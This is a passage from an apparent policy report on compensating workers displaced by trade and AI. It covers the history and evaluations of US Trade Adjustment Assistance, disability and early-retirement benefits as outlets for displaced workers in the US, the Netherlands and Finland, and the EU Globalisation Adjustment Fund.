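The table uses figures from *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, rounded to the nearest thousand workers, to show how much approvals varied.

| Fiscal year | Workers covered by petitions | Workers certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to March 1975 | 121,000 | 54,000 | 44% |
| 1976 | 220,000 | 144,000 | 66% |
| 1980 | 841,000 | 685,000 | 81% |
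| 1981 | 355,000 | 51,000 | 14% |
| 1982 | 158,000 | 19,000 | 12% |
| 1986 | 168,000 | 93,000 | 55% |

The Labor Department certified more than 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, half of them in 1980, when Japanese cars were taking sales from American carmakers. Spending reached $1.6 billion that year. The cost, and evidence that most recipients had returned to their old jobs, made TAA an easy target when President Reagan took office.

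Reagan also objected that the program was unfair. He told Congress that it paid people who lost jobs to foreign competition more than "their friends and neighbors who are laid off due to domestic competition." Nixon had made much the same point, but he wanted to raise everyone else's benefits. In 1981 Congress cut the trade allowance to the level of the worker's unemployment benefit and started it only after that benefit ran out. A worker who had earned $300 a week could get $210 under the 1974 rules, but after the change would get only what the state paid in unemployment benefits, perhaps $150.

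Approvals, by contrast, fell because the Labor Department began to reject borderline petitions that it would previously have accepted. For a time, an assistant secretary personally reviewed every petition for 50 or more workers. The legal test was the same in 1982 as in 1980, because Congress repealed a planned tightening before it took effect. The department certified about 592,000 auto workers in 1980 but only 65 in 1982. Some of the later petitions may have been weaker, since the department had already certified so many workers in the industry. But approvals had also changed sharply in 1969 without any change in the law. Officials who decide whether imports "contributed importantly" to a layoff have a lot of discretion, and an administration that dislikes a program can use that discretion to shrink it without asking Congress.

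### Recovery and expiry

TAA recovered after Congress renewed it in 1986, and later trade bills extended it. In 1993, as part of the North American Free Trade Agreement, Congress covered workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002 it added a tax credit for health insurance and covered more workers who made components. The largest expansion came in the 2009 stimulus law, which admitted service workers for the first time and extended income support to up to two and a half years for people in training. The Labor Department certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal 2010, the most since 1980.

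The 2015 renewal was temporary. From July 2021 the law again excluded service workers, and after June 2022 the Labor Department could not approve new petitions. The House passed extensions in November 2021 and February 2022, each as part of a much larger bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023), the first bill became law without the TAA provisions, and the Senate dropped them from the second. By fiscal 2023 only 6,886 people were still participating (*TAA Termination Impacts* (2024)). Connecticut still tells laid-off workers that the U.S. Labor Department cannot accept new petitions (*What is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for laid off workers?*).

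About 35 years into the program, Kapstein's *Trade Liberalization and the Politics of Trade Adjustment Assistance* attributed its long life to institutional inertia. That seems right for that period, but the program lapsed in 2022 because Congress did not renew it. Unemployment insurance continues unless Congress votes to stop it, so the many stages at which someone can block a bill protect it. TAA needed a new vote every few years, so those same stages made it harder to keep. Congress had renewed it 18 times, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Why U.S. Policymakers Should Renew TAA (For Everyone)* (2022). This is an important qualification to path dependence, because an existing program is hard to remove only if it continues when legislators do nothing.

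Nothing comparable replaced TAA. Workers who lose jobs to imports now depend on ordinary unemployment insurance and the general retraining system, which either existed when Kennedy proposed TAA or grew out of programs that did.

### Whom the program reached

From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Equitable Growth compares these figures and concludes that the program did not reach most of the workers it was meant to help.

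The comparison is rough and depends on how long the 2 million losses took. Over five years, they would come to 400,000 a year, of which TAA covered at most a third. Over ten years, they would come to 200,000 a year, of which it covered up to 65%. Both shares are too high, because TAA also covered people who lost jobs to imports from other countries. The gap is clearer in training, where no more than an eighth to a quarter of these workers started a course. Some of the workers TAA did not help turned to disability benefits.

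Many of the exclusions came from the rules. Before 2009, for example, factory workers could qualify but service workers could not. In the 1980s the Labor Department usually certified people who made shoes and rejected people who made the rubber heels for them. It certified one Pennsylvania steel company's workers one year and rejected them the next, just before the company closed, because imports had not risen in that final year. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the process reliably kept out people whom trade had not affected but was much less reliable at including those it had affected indirectly.

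Other workers missed out because they did not know about the program. In the 1970s most workers who heard of it did so through a union, a colleague or their employer, and only one-third of recipients knew they could get training. Unions also filed many of the petitions. Few private-sector office workers belong to a union today, so a program that relied on petitions would probably reach fewer of the workers displaced by AI.

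TAA also did little for the places that lost factories. When a plant closed, nearby shops and restaurants lost customers, but their employees could not qualify for TAA. A community program created alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement took more than three years to write its guidelines and start paying out, and received less than $45 million in total.

### Whether it helped those who got it

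The best-known evaluation, by Mathematica in 2012, found that TAA participants were worse off overall than similar unemployed people who had not taken part, even counting their benefits. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up the income they lost while training. Including the cost to the government, Mathematica estimated the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant. This estimate leaves out any gain from trade agreements that the program may have made possible.

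A 2018 study by the economist Benjamin Hyman, who later co-wrote the research on retraining AI-exposed workers, found the opposite. Hyman noticed that some Labor Department investigators approved far more petitions than others did, even within the same industry. If petitions are assigned to investigators more or less by chance, similar groups of workers can have different outcomes only because of who reviewed their petitions.

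Suppose, for example, that lenient investigators approve 80% of petitions and strict ones 60%, and that workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators later earn $2,000 more on average. The extra approvals affect only 20% of the workers but have to account for the whole difference, so the estimated gain is $2,000 divided by 0.2, or $10,000 for each additional worker approved.

Using 20 years of Census data, Hyman found that workers who retrained through TAA earned about $50,000 more over ten years, despite giving up roughly $10,000 in income while training. They were also more likely to change industries and to move to places with better jobs. The gains faded only in states where training was short. Hyman calculated that the program more than repaid its cost to society.

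The two studies disagree for several reasons. Mathematica's estimated loss of $53,802 includes government spending, while Hyman's estimated gain of $50,000 counts only earnings, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. Mathematica also stopped after four years, which captured all the lost wages but only some of the later benefit. Its participants were looking for work during and after the Great Recession, which may have delayed their recovery. They may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the records did not show, such as having spent longer in a single declining industry.

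Hyman's study handles that last problem better, so it is the stronger evidence on whether TAA caused the gains. But it measures the effect on workers whose petitions were borderline enough for the choice of investigator to matter, and the effect may differ for workers whose cases were obvious. Earlier studies fall somewhere in between. One published in 2011 found no overall benefit from TAA, but participants who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work. Part of that difference could come from who enrolled.

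### Paying people to take a lower-paid job

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Congress discussed the idea for TAA in 1987, started a pilot in 2002 and expanded it in 2009. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference for two years, up to $10,000 in total.

For example, a worker whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year and reach the $10,000 limit at the end of the second year. A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $30,000 would get $15,000 a year and reach the limit after eight months. The $10,000 would cover one-sixth of the $60,000 in wages that worker lost over two years.

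Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the program in 2024 by comparing workers just under 50 when they lost their jobs with those just over. The two groups were much alike, except that only the older workers could get wage insurance. Eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8% to 17% during the first two years, after which the effect faded to nothing. Eligibility also raised total earnings by $18,000 over four years. The researchers calculated that the government received more in extra revenue than it paid out, even before counting any savings on disability benefits.

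That result counters an objection in the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which dismissed wage insurance payments as "handouts". It also helps explain why wage insurance looks better than training in the short run. Trainees stay out of work and lose income in the hope of earning more later, while wage insurance pays only people who have already found a job.

The evidence for wage insurance comes from workers around 50, though, and a 30-year-old might be better off training for a new occupation than hurrying into a lower-paid job. It also comes from a period when displaced workers could find lower-paid jobs. If AI greatly reduced the number of those jobs, wage insurance would help only the people who got one. Few people used wage insurance even before TAA expired. In fiscal 2021, 11% of TAA participants received it, compared with 51% who received training.

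### Effects on voters and on demands for tariffs

TAA was supposed to reduce opposition to trade as well as help workers, and there is some evidence that it did. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, studied the 2004 presidential election and found that job losses cost the incumbent party more votes when foreign competition had caused them. The effect was larger in areas where officials had rejected a greater share of TAA applicants. Margalit checked whether the government had turned down more petitions in Democratic areas, and found that this did not explain the result.

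Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found a similar pattern in 25 years of county data. In counties where more TAA petitions had succeeded, people were less likely to ask the government for tariffs. Rejected petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties with higher TAA approval rates gave Donald Trump a somewhat smaller share of the vote in the 2016 Republican primary and in the general election.

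These are correlations between places, and counties with high approval rates may differ from others in ways that also affect voting. Strong unions, for instance, could both prepare better petitions and influence how people vote. But the three studies point in the same direction, and the policy feedback they describe matters for AI. If compensation reduces opposition to a new technology, companies and politicians who want to deploy it quickly have a reason to pay for compensation. The first two studies also suggest that compensation reduces opposition only if workers actually receive it.

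### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Officials often found it hard to decide whether imports had caused a layoff, even with good evidence. Customs records show what entered the country, trade statistics show foreign producers' share of sales, and a factory's move to Mexico can be verified. AI leaves much less of a record. A company can lay off some of its staff and give the rest better software, and nobody outside the company may know which tasks the software took over.

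Even the looser 1974 test would suit AI job losses badly. It required a fall in the firm's sales or production, which makes sense when imports take its customers. But a firm that replaces staff with AI may produce more. If Congress only added "artificial intelligence" to the old law's list of causes, the Labor Department might have to reject workers whose employers replaced them without a fall in sales or production.

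The causes of job loss would also overlap. The Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1987 that imports, domestic competition and automation in response to competition were hard to separate. With AI, one translation agency might close because its clients now use AI, though the agency itself may never have bought any. A second might survive by adopting AI and cutting its prices, and a third might lose business to the second. Translators at all three would have lost work because of AI, but only the second agency would have replaced its own staff with it.

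People who were never hired have no layoff to investigate. A graduate who would have been hired five years ago cannot identify the employer that would have hired them, let alone get two other people to sign a petition.

One option is to ask employers whether AI caused a layoff, as New York State now does with a mandatory checkbox on its official layoff notices. Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student writing for the labor-law blog OnLabor, suggests that states could go further and enroll workers in benefits automatically when they receive a layoff notice. That would avoid the months that people used to lose in filing petitions. But New York requires a notice only from employers with at least 50 employees, and only when a layoff affects a third of the workforce or at least 250 people at one site, so smaller cuts and unfilled vacancies would not count. And if benefits depended on the checkbox, employers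 could decide who got them. They might leave the box blank to avoid bad publicity, or tick it too readily to impress investors.

Another option is to certify whole industries or occupations. Officials could decide that customer service work is at high risk from AI, for example, and help anyone who loses a job in it. Congress considered a version of this for TAA in 1987. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that, because foreign competition was so widespread, the program might be open to nearly all of the roughly 1 million manufacturing workers displaced each year. AI may affect an even wider range of jobs, so a list of exposed occupations could grow to cover much of the workforce.

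People who lost their jobs for reasons other than trade also need help, so paying some of them is a smaller problem than it sounds. In 2022, the Progressive Policy Institute proposed dropping the trade test. TAA covered about 107,000 workers in fiscal 2021 on a budget of $633.6 million, or roughly $5,900 each. At that rate, a program for 1 million displaced workers would cost about $6 billion a year. The institute thought the government could save some of this by no longer investigating why workers lost their jobs and by merging other programs.

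That estimate assumes people would use the program about as much as before, but a simpler application would probably attract more. It also takes 1 million as an upper limit, which severe AI displacement could easily exceed. Still, the proposal is fairer and faster than a test of cause. A waitress whose restaurant closes needs an income as much as an accountant replaced by an AI system, but a program limited to AI job losses would give more to the accountant. Equitable Growth similarly proposes putting most of the money into better support for all displaced workers, with something extra for those who face unusual difficulties because of AI.

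One good argument for keeping a separate program is that workers in a disappearing occupation may need longer training than people who can return to similar work, and a general benefit might not last long enough for them. But a caseworker could judge who needs longer training from the jobs now available, without having to establish why a worker lost their last job.

### A program that depends on a bargain

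Congress usually renewed TAA alongside trade bills. Presidents wanted authority to negotiate trade agreements, some legislators wanted help for workers, and each side needed the other's votes. This bargain got the program started after earlier proposals had failed, but it also left supporters with less to offer once presidents stopped seeking new agreements. By the time TAA expired, President Trump had raised tariffs and President Biden was not trying to lower many of them.

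Congress cut the allowances in 1981 without reversing the tariff reductions that unions had accepted in exchange for them. Uncertainty about funding also made the program less effective. In the 1980s states had to apply for administrative money each year, so many did not hire permanent staff for the program.

A deal over AI could go the same way. Suppose Congress overrides state AI regulations and, in return, funds benefits for displaced workers for five years. The benefits would then end unless Congress renewed them, while the override would stay in force unless Congress repealed it. Workers' representatives would have to win the benefits again, this time without being able to offer their support for the override in exchange. Before TAA expired, Senator Gary Peters proposed extending it to workers displaced by automation, and the TAA Modernization Act of 2026 is an attempt to revive the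 program.

Congress could make the benefits as permanent as the concession by leaving out the expiry date and paying for the program from a source that grows as AI spreads. Dunn suggests that states charge AI companies a fee as a condition of their licenses. The trust fund of 1974 would similarly have used money from imports to help the workers they displaced. It failed because an office in the White House could decline to create it, so a new law would need to send the fees to the program automatically.

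## Disability insurance and early retirement as outlets for displaced workers

Workers who did not receive Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) could still claim benefits unrelated to trade. A 58-year-old factory worker with a bad back may keep working for years, then apply for disability benefits once the factory closes. Because this requires no new legislation, a government can end up supporting many displaced workers through programs it designed for people who were ill or old.

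### What Chinese imports added to each benefit

Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), measured how government transfers changed as Chinese imports grew between 1990 and 2007. They compared 722 local labor markets across the United States whose industries faced different levels of Chinese competition. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, annual government transfers rose by about $58 per resident.

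| Type of transfer | Increase per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | $10.00 |
| Social Security Disability Insurance | $8.40 |
| Food assistance, cash welfare and Supplemental Security Income | $7.20 |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
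| All transfers, including some not listed | $57.73 |

Spending on disability insurance rose by about 37 times as many dollars as spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). TAA grew fastest in percentage terms, but it paid out only about $2 a year per American. The estimates for medical benefits, unemployment insurance and TAA are so imprecise that the true increase could be zero. Those for disability insurance, income support and education aid are much more precise.

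The method also gives more weight to long-lasting benefits, because it compares the payments an area received at the start and end of each period and so misses much of the unemployment insurance that people used up in between. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), a follow-up, found that unemployment benefits did rise at first in the areas most exposed to Chinese competition, but that the increase was gone after 2013.

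For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points. About a quarter of those who lost work were looking for another job, and the rest had left the labor force. Roughly one in ten went onto disability insurance. Wage income fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult, and the extra benefits replaced only a small part of that loss.

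According to a critique from the think tank AEI, later studies, which corrected problems in the original, tend to find an effect less than half as large. A smaller effect would reduce the figures in the table, but there is no obvious reason it would put TAA ahead of disability insurance.

### Why people apply after losing a job

Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) often pays people until they reach retirement age. Applicants normally have to be out of work already, so applying is risky for anyone with a job. Autor and Duggan, in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003), use the term "conditional applicants" for people who would apply only if they lost their jobs. Looser screening or higher benefits enlarge this group, but the full effect appears only when layoffs begin.

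In 1980 Congress ordered more frequent reviews of people already on SSDI. Over the next three years the Social Security Administration found that 380,000 of them, 40% of those it reviewed, no longer qualified. The reviews coincided with a deep recession, and 17 states refused to carry them out. In 1984 Congress reversed course and told the agency to give more weight to pain, to evidence from applicants' own doctors, and to how well people with mental illness could function at work.

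Benefits for low-paid workers also rose relative to their wages, without a change to the formula. The formula replaces 90% of average monthly earnings up to one threshold, 32% from there to a second threshold, and 15% above that. If the thresholds were $1,000 and $6,000, a worker who had averaged $1,000 a month would get $900 (90%), while one who had averaged $10,000 would get $3,100 (31%). The thresholds rise with the national average wage, so when low-paid workers' wages fell behind the average, the formula replaced a larger share of their pay. For a man aged 55 to 61 at the 10th percentile of earnings for men his age, SSDI would have replaced 52% of earnings in 1979 and 74% in 1999.

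Autor and Duggan estimate that these changes, together with weaker demand for less-skilled workers, doubled the rate at which high school dropouts left the labor force after losing a job. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so this lowered the unemployment rate by half a percentage point. In a later article, they report that the share of people aged 25 to 64 on SSDI rose from 2.2% in 1985 to 4.1% in 2005. If workers displaced by AI moved onto disability benefits in the same way, the unemployment rate would understate how many people had lost work.

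### The Dutch disability scheme

The Netherlands went much further. In 1967 it merged its separate schemes for work injuries and other disabilities into one, the WAO, which paid 80% of a worker's last salary whatever had caused the disability. The government expected no more than 150,000 claimants.

de Vroom and Rovers, in *Development of the Disability Regulations in the Netherlands*, an account by two officials at the Dutch social affairs ministry, describe what happened instead. Disability schemes paid the equivalent of 195,000 full-year benefits in 1970 and 610,000 in 1980, partly because a 1976 law gave all residents a right to a basic benefit. By the end of 1992, 912,000 people were receiving disability benefits. Yet the Dutch lived longer than most Europeans and used less medication, and claims for short-term sickness had grown far more slowly than claims for disability.

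One reason was a clause that let examiners consider whether a partly disabled person could find a job. Legislators had included it to help disabled people return to work. But when jobs were scarce, examiners could use it to classify someone with a modest impairment as fully disabled.

Dutch employers liked disability insurance because it saved them money. *The Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment in the Netherlands* (Koning and Lindeboom, 2015) reports that severance pay was generally a month's salary for each year of work, which could add up to three or four years' pay for an older worker. Until 1996 an employer could avoid severance pay by moving the worker onto sick leave and then disability benefits, without paying for either. Workers preferred disability benefits because, unlike unemployment benefits, they had no time limit and did not require a job search. Unions also had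 reason to support the arrangement, since their collective agreements often raised the benefit to 80% or even 90% of former pay for the first few years.

Employers, workers and examiners had thus turned a health benefit into a pension for people whom declining industries no longer needed. It is hard to say how many recipients were really unemployed. Koning and Lindeboom cite an estimate by Aarts and de Jong of between 33% and 51% in the 1980s, and one by Koning and van Vuuren of about a quarter of new recipients from 1993 to 2002. *Hidden unemployment in disability insurance in the Netherlands* (2006), from CPB, the government's economic forecasting bureau, estimates an average of about 11% for 1994 to 2003, falling steeply over the period. The methods differ, and the later estimates also cover years when the government was tightening the rules.

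### How the Netherlands reduced its caseload

In the mid-1980s the Dutch government cut disability benefits to 70% of pay and abolished the clause on job prospects. It thought unemployment accounted for at least half of disability payments, so it expected them to fall sharply. But examiners went on declaring people fully disabled much as before, so the number of recipients kept rising. This is an example of path dependence within an agency, because staff kept the habits they had formed under the old law.

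From 1993, Dutch examiners had to consider any work a person could still do, regardless of education or previous occupation. If a former scientist could do simple office work, they calculated the degree of disability from an office worker's pay. They also reassessed existing recipients under 50. Of the 53,000 people they saw in 1994, 37% lost the whole benefit and 15% lost part of it, but a year later only 22% of these people were working more hours. The Social Democrats lost almost half their members because of the fight over benefit cuts, and private supplements soon made up for most of the reduction. By 2002, almost 1 million people, about 11% of insured workers, were receiving the benefit, according to Groneck (2023).

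The reforms that worked gave employers a reason to keep people off disability benefits. From 1996 employers had to pay sick workers' wages. From 1998 their disability premiums depended on how many of their workers went onto benefits, much as American employers' unemployment taxes depend on layoffs. A 2002 rule required the employer and worker to draw up a return-to-work plan within eight weeks of an absence starting. The share of insured workers starting disability benefits each year fell from 1.4% in 2001 to 0.8% in 2004. In 2006 a new law raised the minimum loss of earning capacity needed to qualify from 15% to 35%, and by 2012 only 7.2% of insured workers were on disability benefits.

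Some of the problem shifted to temporary workers, whose disability costs employers did not bear. Their share of new awards rose from 42% in 2007 to 55% in 2011. Men in poor health became somewhat more likely to work, but the share of unhealthy people with neither a job nor a disability benefit grew. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Disability Insurance in the Netherlands*, employers also became more reluctant to hire people with health problems.

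### Early retirement in Finland

In Finland, unemployment insurance gave older workers a route out of work. Those who lost their jobs could collect ordinary benefits for up to 500 working days, and those who were at least 61 when these ran out could stay on benefits until they retired. Researchers call this the "unemployment tunnel".

*Technology, Labour Market Institutions and Early Retirement* (Yashiro, Kyyrä and colleagues, 2021) tested whether automation made people more likely to use Finland's "unemployment tunnel", which lets older workers who lose their jobs draw unemployment benefits until they retire. For workers in an occupation with an average risk of automation, access to the tunnel raised the yearly probability of leaving employment by 1.8 percentage points. For workers aged 50 or over without access, a high risk of automation raised it by 1.1 points. Access and high risk together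 raised the probability by 4 points, more than the sum of the two effects. At ages 57 and 58, that was an 80% increase, which implies a rise from about 5% a year to 9%.

The Finnish government has since decided to abolish the extended benefit for people born in 1965 or later. The researchers' simulations suggest that abolishing it keeps workers at high risk of automation employed considerably longer and has little effect on other workers. But it also removes an income from people who may struggle to find another job, so the researchers recommend giving them more training and job-search help.

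### What happens when retraining cannot keep up

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models how the speed of AI adoption affects the number of people who leave work for good. Displaced workers join a queue to retrain and move into new jobs. While they wait, they sometimes get a chance to leave the labor force for a disability or retirement benefit, and they take it if it looks better than staying. The number who complete the move each year is:

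M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

M is the number of workers who complete the move in a year, and U is the number in the queue. Z is capacity, the most workers who could complete it in a year. ρ is the rate at which each worker would complete it without congestion, which Levy Yeyati sets at 1.26 a year using federal training records. The constant e is about 2.718.

Dividing M by U gives each worker's completion rate. When ρU/Z equals 1, this rate is 1 − e^(−1), or 63% of normal. When ρU/Z equals 4, it is (1 − e^(−4))/4, or 25% of normal. The table applies this to a workforce of 100 million, using Levy Yeyati's main value for capacity, 2.625% of the workforce a year. The average waits assume that congestion stays constant and nobody gives up.

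| ρU/Z | Workers in the queue | Completions per year | Completion rate, as a share of normal | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Very few | Very few | 100% | 9.5 months |
| 1 | 2.1 million | 1.7 million | 63% | 15 months |
| 4 | 8.3 million | 2.6 million | 25% | 39 months |

Levy Yeyati compares two transitions that end with the same amount of automation. AI adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slower transition and 4.4 years in the faster one. The faster transition raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labor force from 8% to 26%. Longer waits cause part of the increase. Retrained workers also enter the remaining occupations in a more concentrated wave, which lowers wages there and makes retraining less worthwhile. About 31.5% of the workforce loses work in both cases, so permanent exits rise from about 2.5%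 of the workforce to 8.2%.

These results depend heavily on assumptions. Levy Yeyati assumes that AI eventually automates 35% of labor tasks and displaces a corresponding share of workers. Nobody has measured capacity, so Levy Yeyati assumes it equals the peak rate of displacement in the slower transition. Displacement in the faster transition peaks at more than three times that rate. With half the capacity, the exit shares would be 24% and 45%.

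The 8% is an input to the model, taken from a January 2024 survey of displaced workers. Levy Yeyati chose the exit rule to reproduce it. The survey recorded people's status at a single time, so it cannot show whether those who had left the labor force would stay out. The model's value for how strongly workers respond to longer waits comes from research on extended unemployment benefits between 2007 and 2011, along with an assumption that a quarter of the people who withdrew did so permanently.

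In the main case, the faster transition is worthwhile only if AI eventually raises labor productivity by at least 7.2%, counting the value of free time to people who leave work. Capacity would probably grow as colleges and employers responded, but growth of 5% a year would lower the required gain only to 6.5%. If AI automated 25% of tasks instead of 35%, the required gain would fall to 3.8%.

Federal programs could supply very little of the retraining capacity in the model. In the 2024 program year, 37,119 dislocated workers received training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, less than 1.5% of the 2.6 million annual completions the model allows per 100 million workers. Almost everyone else would have to rely on employers, colleges or their own job search.

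### Whether younger office workers could use these benefits

In the survey behind Levy Yeyati's 8%, about 18% of displaced workers aged 55 to 67 had left the labor force, compared with 6% of those aged 35 to 54 and 4% of those aged 20 to 34. The model applies the same exit rule to every age group, so it probably overstates how many people would leave the labor force if AI mainly displaced younger workers.

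Social Security retirement pensions start at 62. SSDI is open to younger people who have worked long enough, but losing a job to AI would not qualify them. The Social Security Administration's regulation *Work which exists in the national economy* does not count people who can still do other work as disabled if they are unemployed because of "technological changes in the industry" or a lack of openings. The old Dutch clause let examiners consider such problems. American examiners do consider how well applicants could adapt to other work given their age and education, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. That generally makes it harder for a 30-year-old graduate to qualify than for a 58-year-old laborer with the same condition.

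SSDI is also less attractive to well-paid workers. In 1999 it would have replaced 54% of earnings for a man in his thirties near the bottom of the pay scale and 28% for one near the top. That year 5.3% of men aged 25 to 39 who had not finished high school received it, compared with 1.1% of those who had.

The Social Security Administration could change the disability rules without a vote in Congress. To judge what other work an applicant could do, the agency still uses job data that the Labor Department developed in 1938 and last updated in 1991, according to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). If AI eliminated many clerical jobs, examiners might reject people because of jobs that hardly exist anymore. The agency had planned to replace the data and to change how much age and education count. The Urban Institute estimated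 that a similar earlier plan could reduce eligibility by up to 30% among new applicants aged 50 and over. The agency dropped the overhaul in November 2025, and the Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that it was still absent from the agency's plans in July 2026.

Younger office workers who qualify for disability benefits will most likely do so because of mental illness. In the Netherlands, mental health problems were more common among disability claimants who were young or worked in administrative and commercial jobs, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions. Mental disorders rose from 30% of new Dutch awards in 1998 to 39% in 2012, while back and joint problems became much less common among recipients. Losing a job can damage mental health, so such claims could rise after AI layoffs without any dishonesty. But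 applicants would still need to show that they could not work, and most unemployed people in their twenties and thirties are able to.

Student aid may be a more realistic outlet for younger workers. In the areas that Autor, Dorn and Hanson studied, education and training aid rose by slightly more per resident than unemployment insurance and Trade Adjustment Assistance combined. A 25-year-old can apply for a grant to return to college without proving an illness or a layoff, even if they have never had a job. However, these grants go mainly to people with low incomes, and the money stops when the course ends.

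## The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund

In 2006 the European Union created the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, its own version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The fund gives national governments money to help people find work after a mass layoff, mainly through career advice, training and support for starting a business. National governments still pay the unemployment benefits. In 2021 the EU opened the fund to workers who lost their jobs to automation, which Congress never did with TAA.

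### From trade to any cause

The fund at first covered only people who lost their jobs because of major changes in world trade, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026). In 2009 the EU added people who lost jobs in the global financial crisis, and the rules for 2014 to 2020 extended this to any new crisis of that kind. A government that applied still had to show that globalization or a crisis had caused the layoffs, much as American workers had to show that imports had caused theirs.

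A 2021 regulation dropped that requirement. A government now only has to describe briefly what led to the layoffs, and any major restructuring counts, including one caused by digitalization or automation. The minimum number of layoffs fell from 500 to 200. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2025), a mid-term review of the fund, removing the need to prove the cause made applications much more efficient and allowed shorter deadlines. That supports the American proposals to help displaced workers without asking why they lost their jobs.

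In April 2025 the Commission proposed helping people before they lose their jobs. Parliament approved the proposal a year later by 566 votes to 67 (European Parliament, *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund*, 2026), and it became law in May 2026. A company that plans at least 200 layoffs can now ask its government to apply for money to retrain the affected workers. The government must forward the request without adding conditions, so it lacks the kind of discretion that US officials used to shrink TAA in the early 1980s.

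To get the new help, a company has to pay the national share of the cost, between 15% and 40%. According to the regulation, companies in this position are often in financial difficulty, so many may be unable to afford it. A profitable company that replaces staff with AI could afford it more easily, but it does not have to ask for the help. Each company can receive at most €4 million a year. The fund has a yearly maximum of about €35 million, and the EU initially reserves 40% of it for people who have already lost their jobs. That leaves about €21 million, enough to give five companies the full amount.

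### One application, from layoff to payment

Once a layoff meets the criteria, a government has 12 weeks to apply. The Commission assesses the application, and then Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives the dates for the retailer Makro in Belgium.

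| Step | Date | Days since application |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium applies | July 3, 2023 | 0 |
| Commission proposes the grant | October 13, 2023 | 102 |
| Parliament and Council approve it | November 22, 2023 | 142 |
| Commission pays Belgium | December 5, 2023 | 155 |

Makro had laid off 1,431 people, but Belgium asked for help for only 421 of them. In two of its applications, Belgium left out workers in Flanders, whom it expected to find jobs with ordinary national help, and the Makro application appears to be one of the two. The fund contributed €2.8 million and Belgium €0.5 million, or about €7,900 for each of the 421 workers.

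Belgium spent the money through an institution it already had. Under regional law in Wallonia, a trade union can ask for a redeployment unit, which normally helps laid-off workers for 12 months. The EU grant allowed the unit to continue for up to 24 months and to offer extra support such as hiring incentives. This is layering on two levels, because the EU expanded an existing fund, which then paid to extend an existing regional service.

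The wait is longer if we count from the layoff. The Cora hypermarket chain closed its stores in Wallonia in December 2025. The Commission proposed aid on July 16, 2026 (García, *La Comisión propone 6,5 millones de euros*, 2026). Parliament approved €3.8 million for 1,010 workers in October, about ten months after the closure (The Brussels Times, *EU Parliament approves €6.91m fund to help redundant workers in three nations*, 2026).

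Such delays do less harm than they did under TAA, because a government can start helping people with its own money and charge the fund later. In five of the first seven cases completed under the 2021 rules, help began before the government had even applied. But some governments cannot or will not take the risk that the EU will reject their application. For car workers in Catalonia, help began almost two years after Spain applied. It reached 93 of the 450 people Spain had planned to help and used 8% of the grant. Those who wanted training took the public employment service's regular courses.

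### How many people it reaches

By late 2025 the fund had provided €719 million in 185 cases, for more than 175,000 workers in 20 countries. That averages roughly 9,000 workers a year and about €4,100 per worker.

The EU initially let the fund spend up to €186 million a year from 2021 to 2027, in 2018 prices. Grants from 2021 to 2024 came to just €52.2 million, or about €13 million a year, and governments spent only 63% of what they received in the seven completed cases. In 2024 the EU cut the yearly maximum to €30 million in 2018 prices, partly to free up money for Ukraine and natural disasters. The Commission proposed €7.5 million for 3,414 workers after Audi closed its Brussels plant and €8.5 million for 5,800 workers after the battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden. Together these two grants would use almost half of the current yearly maximum.

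The fund reaches only a small share of the people who lose jobs in large layoffs. In 2024 employers in the EU announced 104 restructurings that would each cut at least 500 jobs, for a total of at least 52,000. Governments applied to the fund three times that year, for help for 3,394 people, or at most 7% of the announced losses. The true share is lower, because many of these layoffs involved far more than 500 people and the count leaves out smaller ones that could also have qualified.

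Twenty of the 27 governments did not apply between 2021 and 2024. More than a third of these told the Commission that national programs or the European Social Fund Plus, the EU's main employment fund, were easier to use or offered better terms. Many also complained about the long procedure. Timing is another obstacle because the fund normally counts layoffs at one company over four months, while the average large restructuring in Europe over the past decade took more than a year. The European Parliament's *Mobilisation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* (2026) points out that several countries have never used the fund despite having layoffs comparable to those elsewhere.

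All seven countries that applied had used the fund before, and Belgium submitted six of the 18 applications. The Commission found that governments handle applications more efficiently with practice. Arthur identified this learning effect as a source of increasing returns, and it helps explain why a fund open to 27 countries mainly serves a few experienced ones.

### Whether it would reach workers displaced by AI

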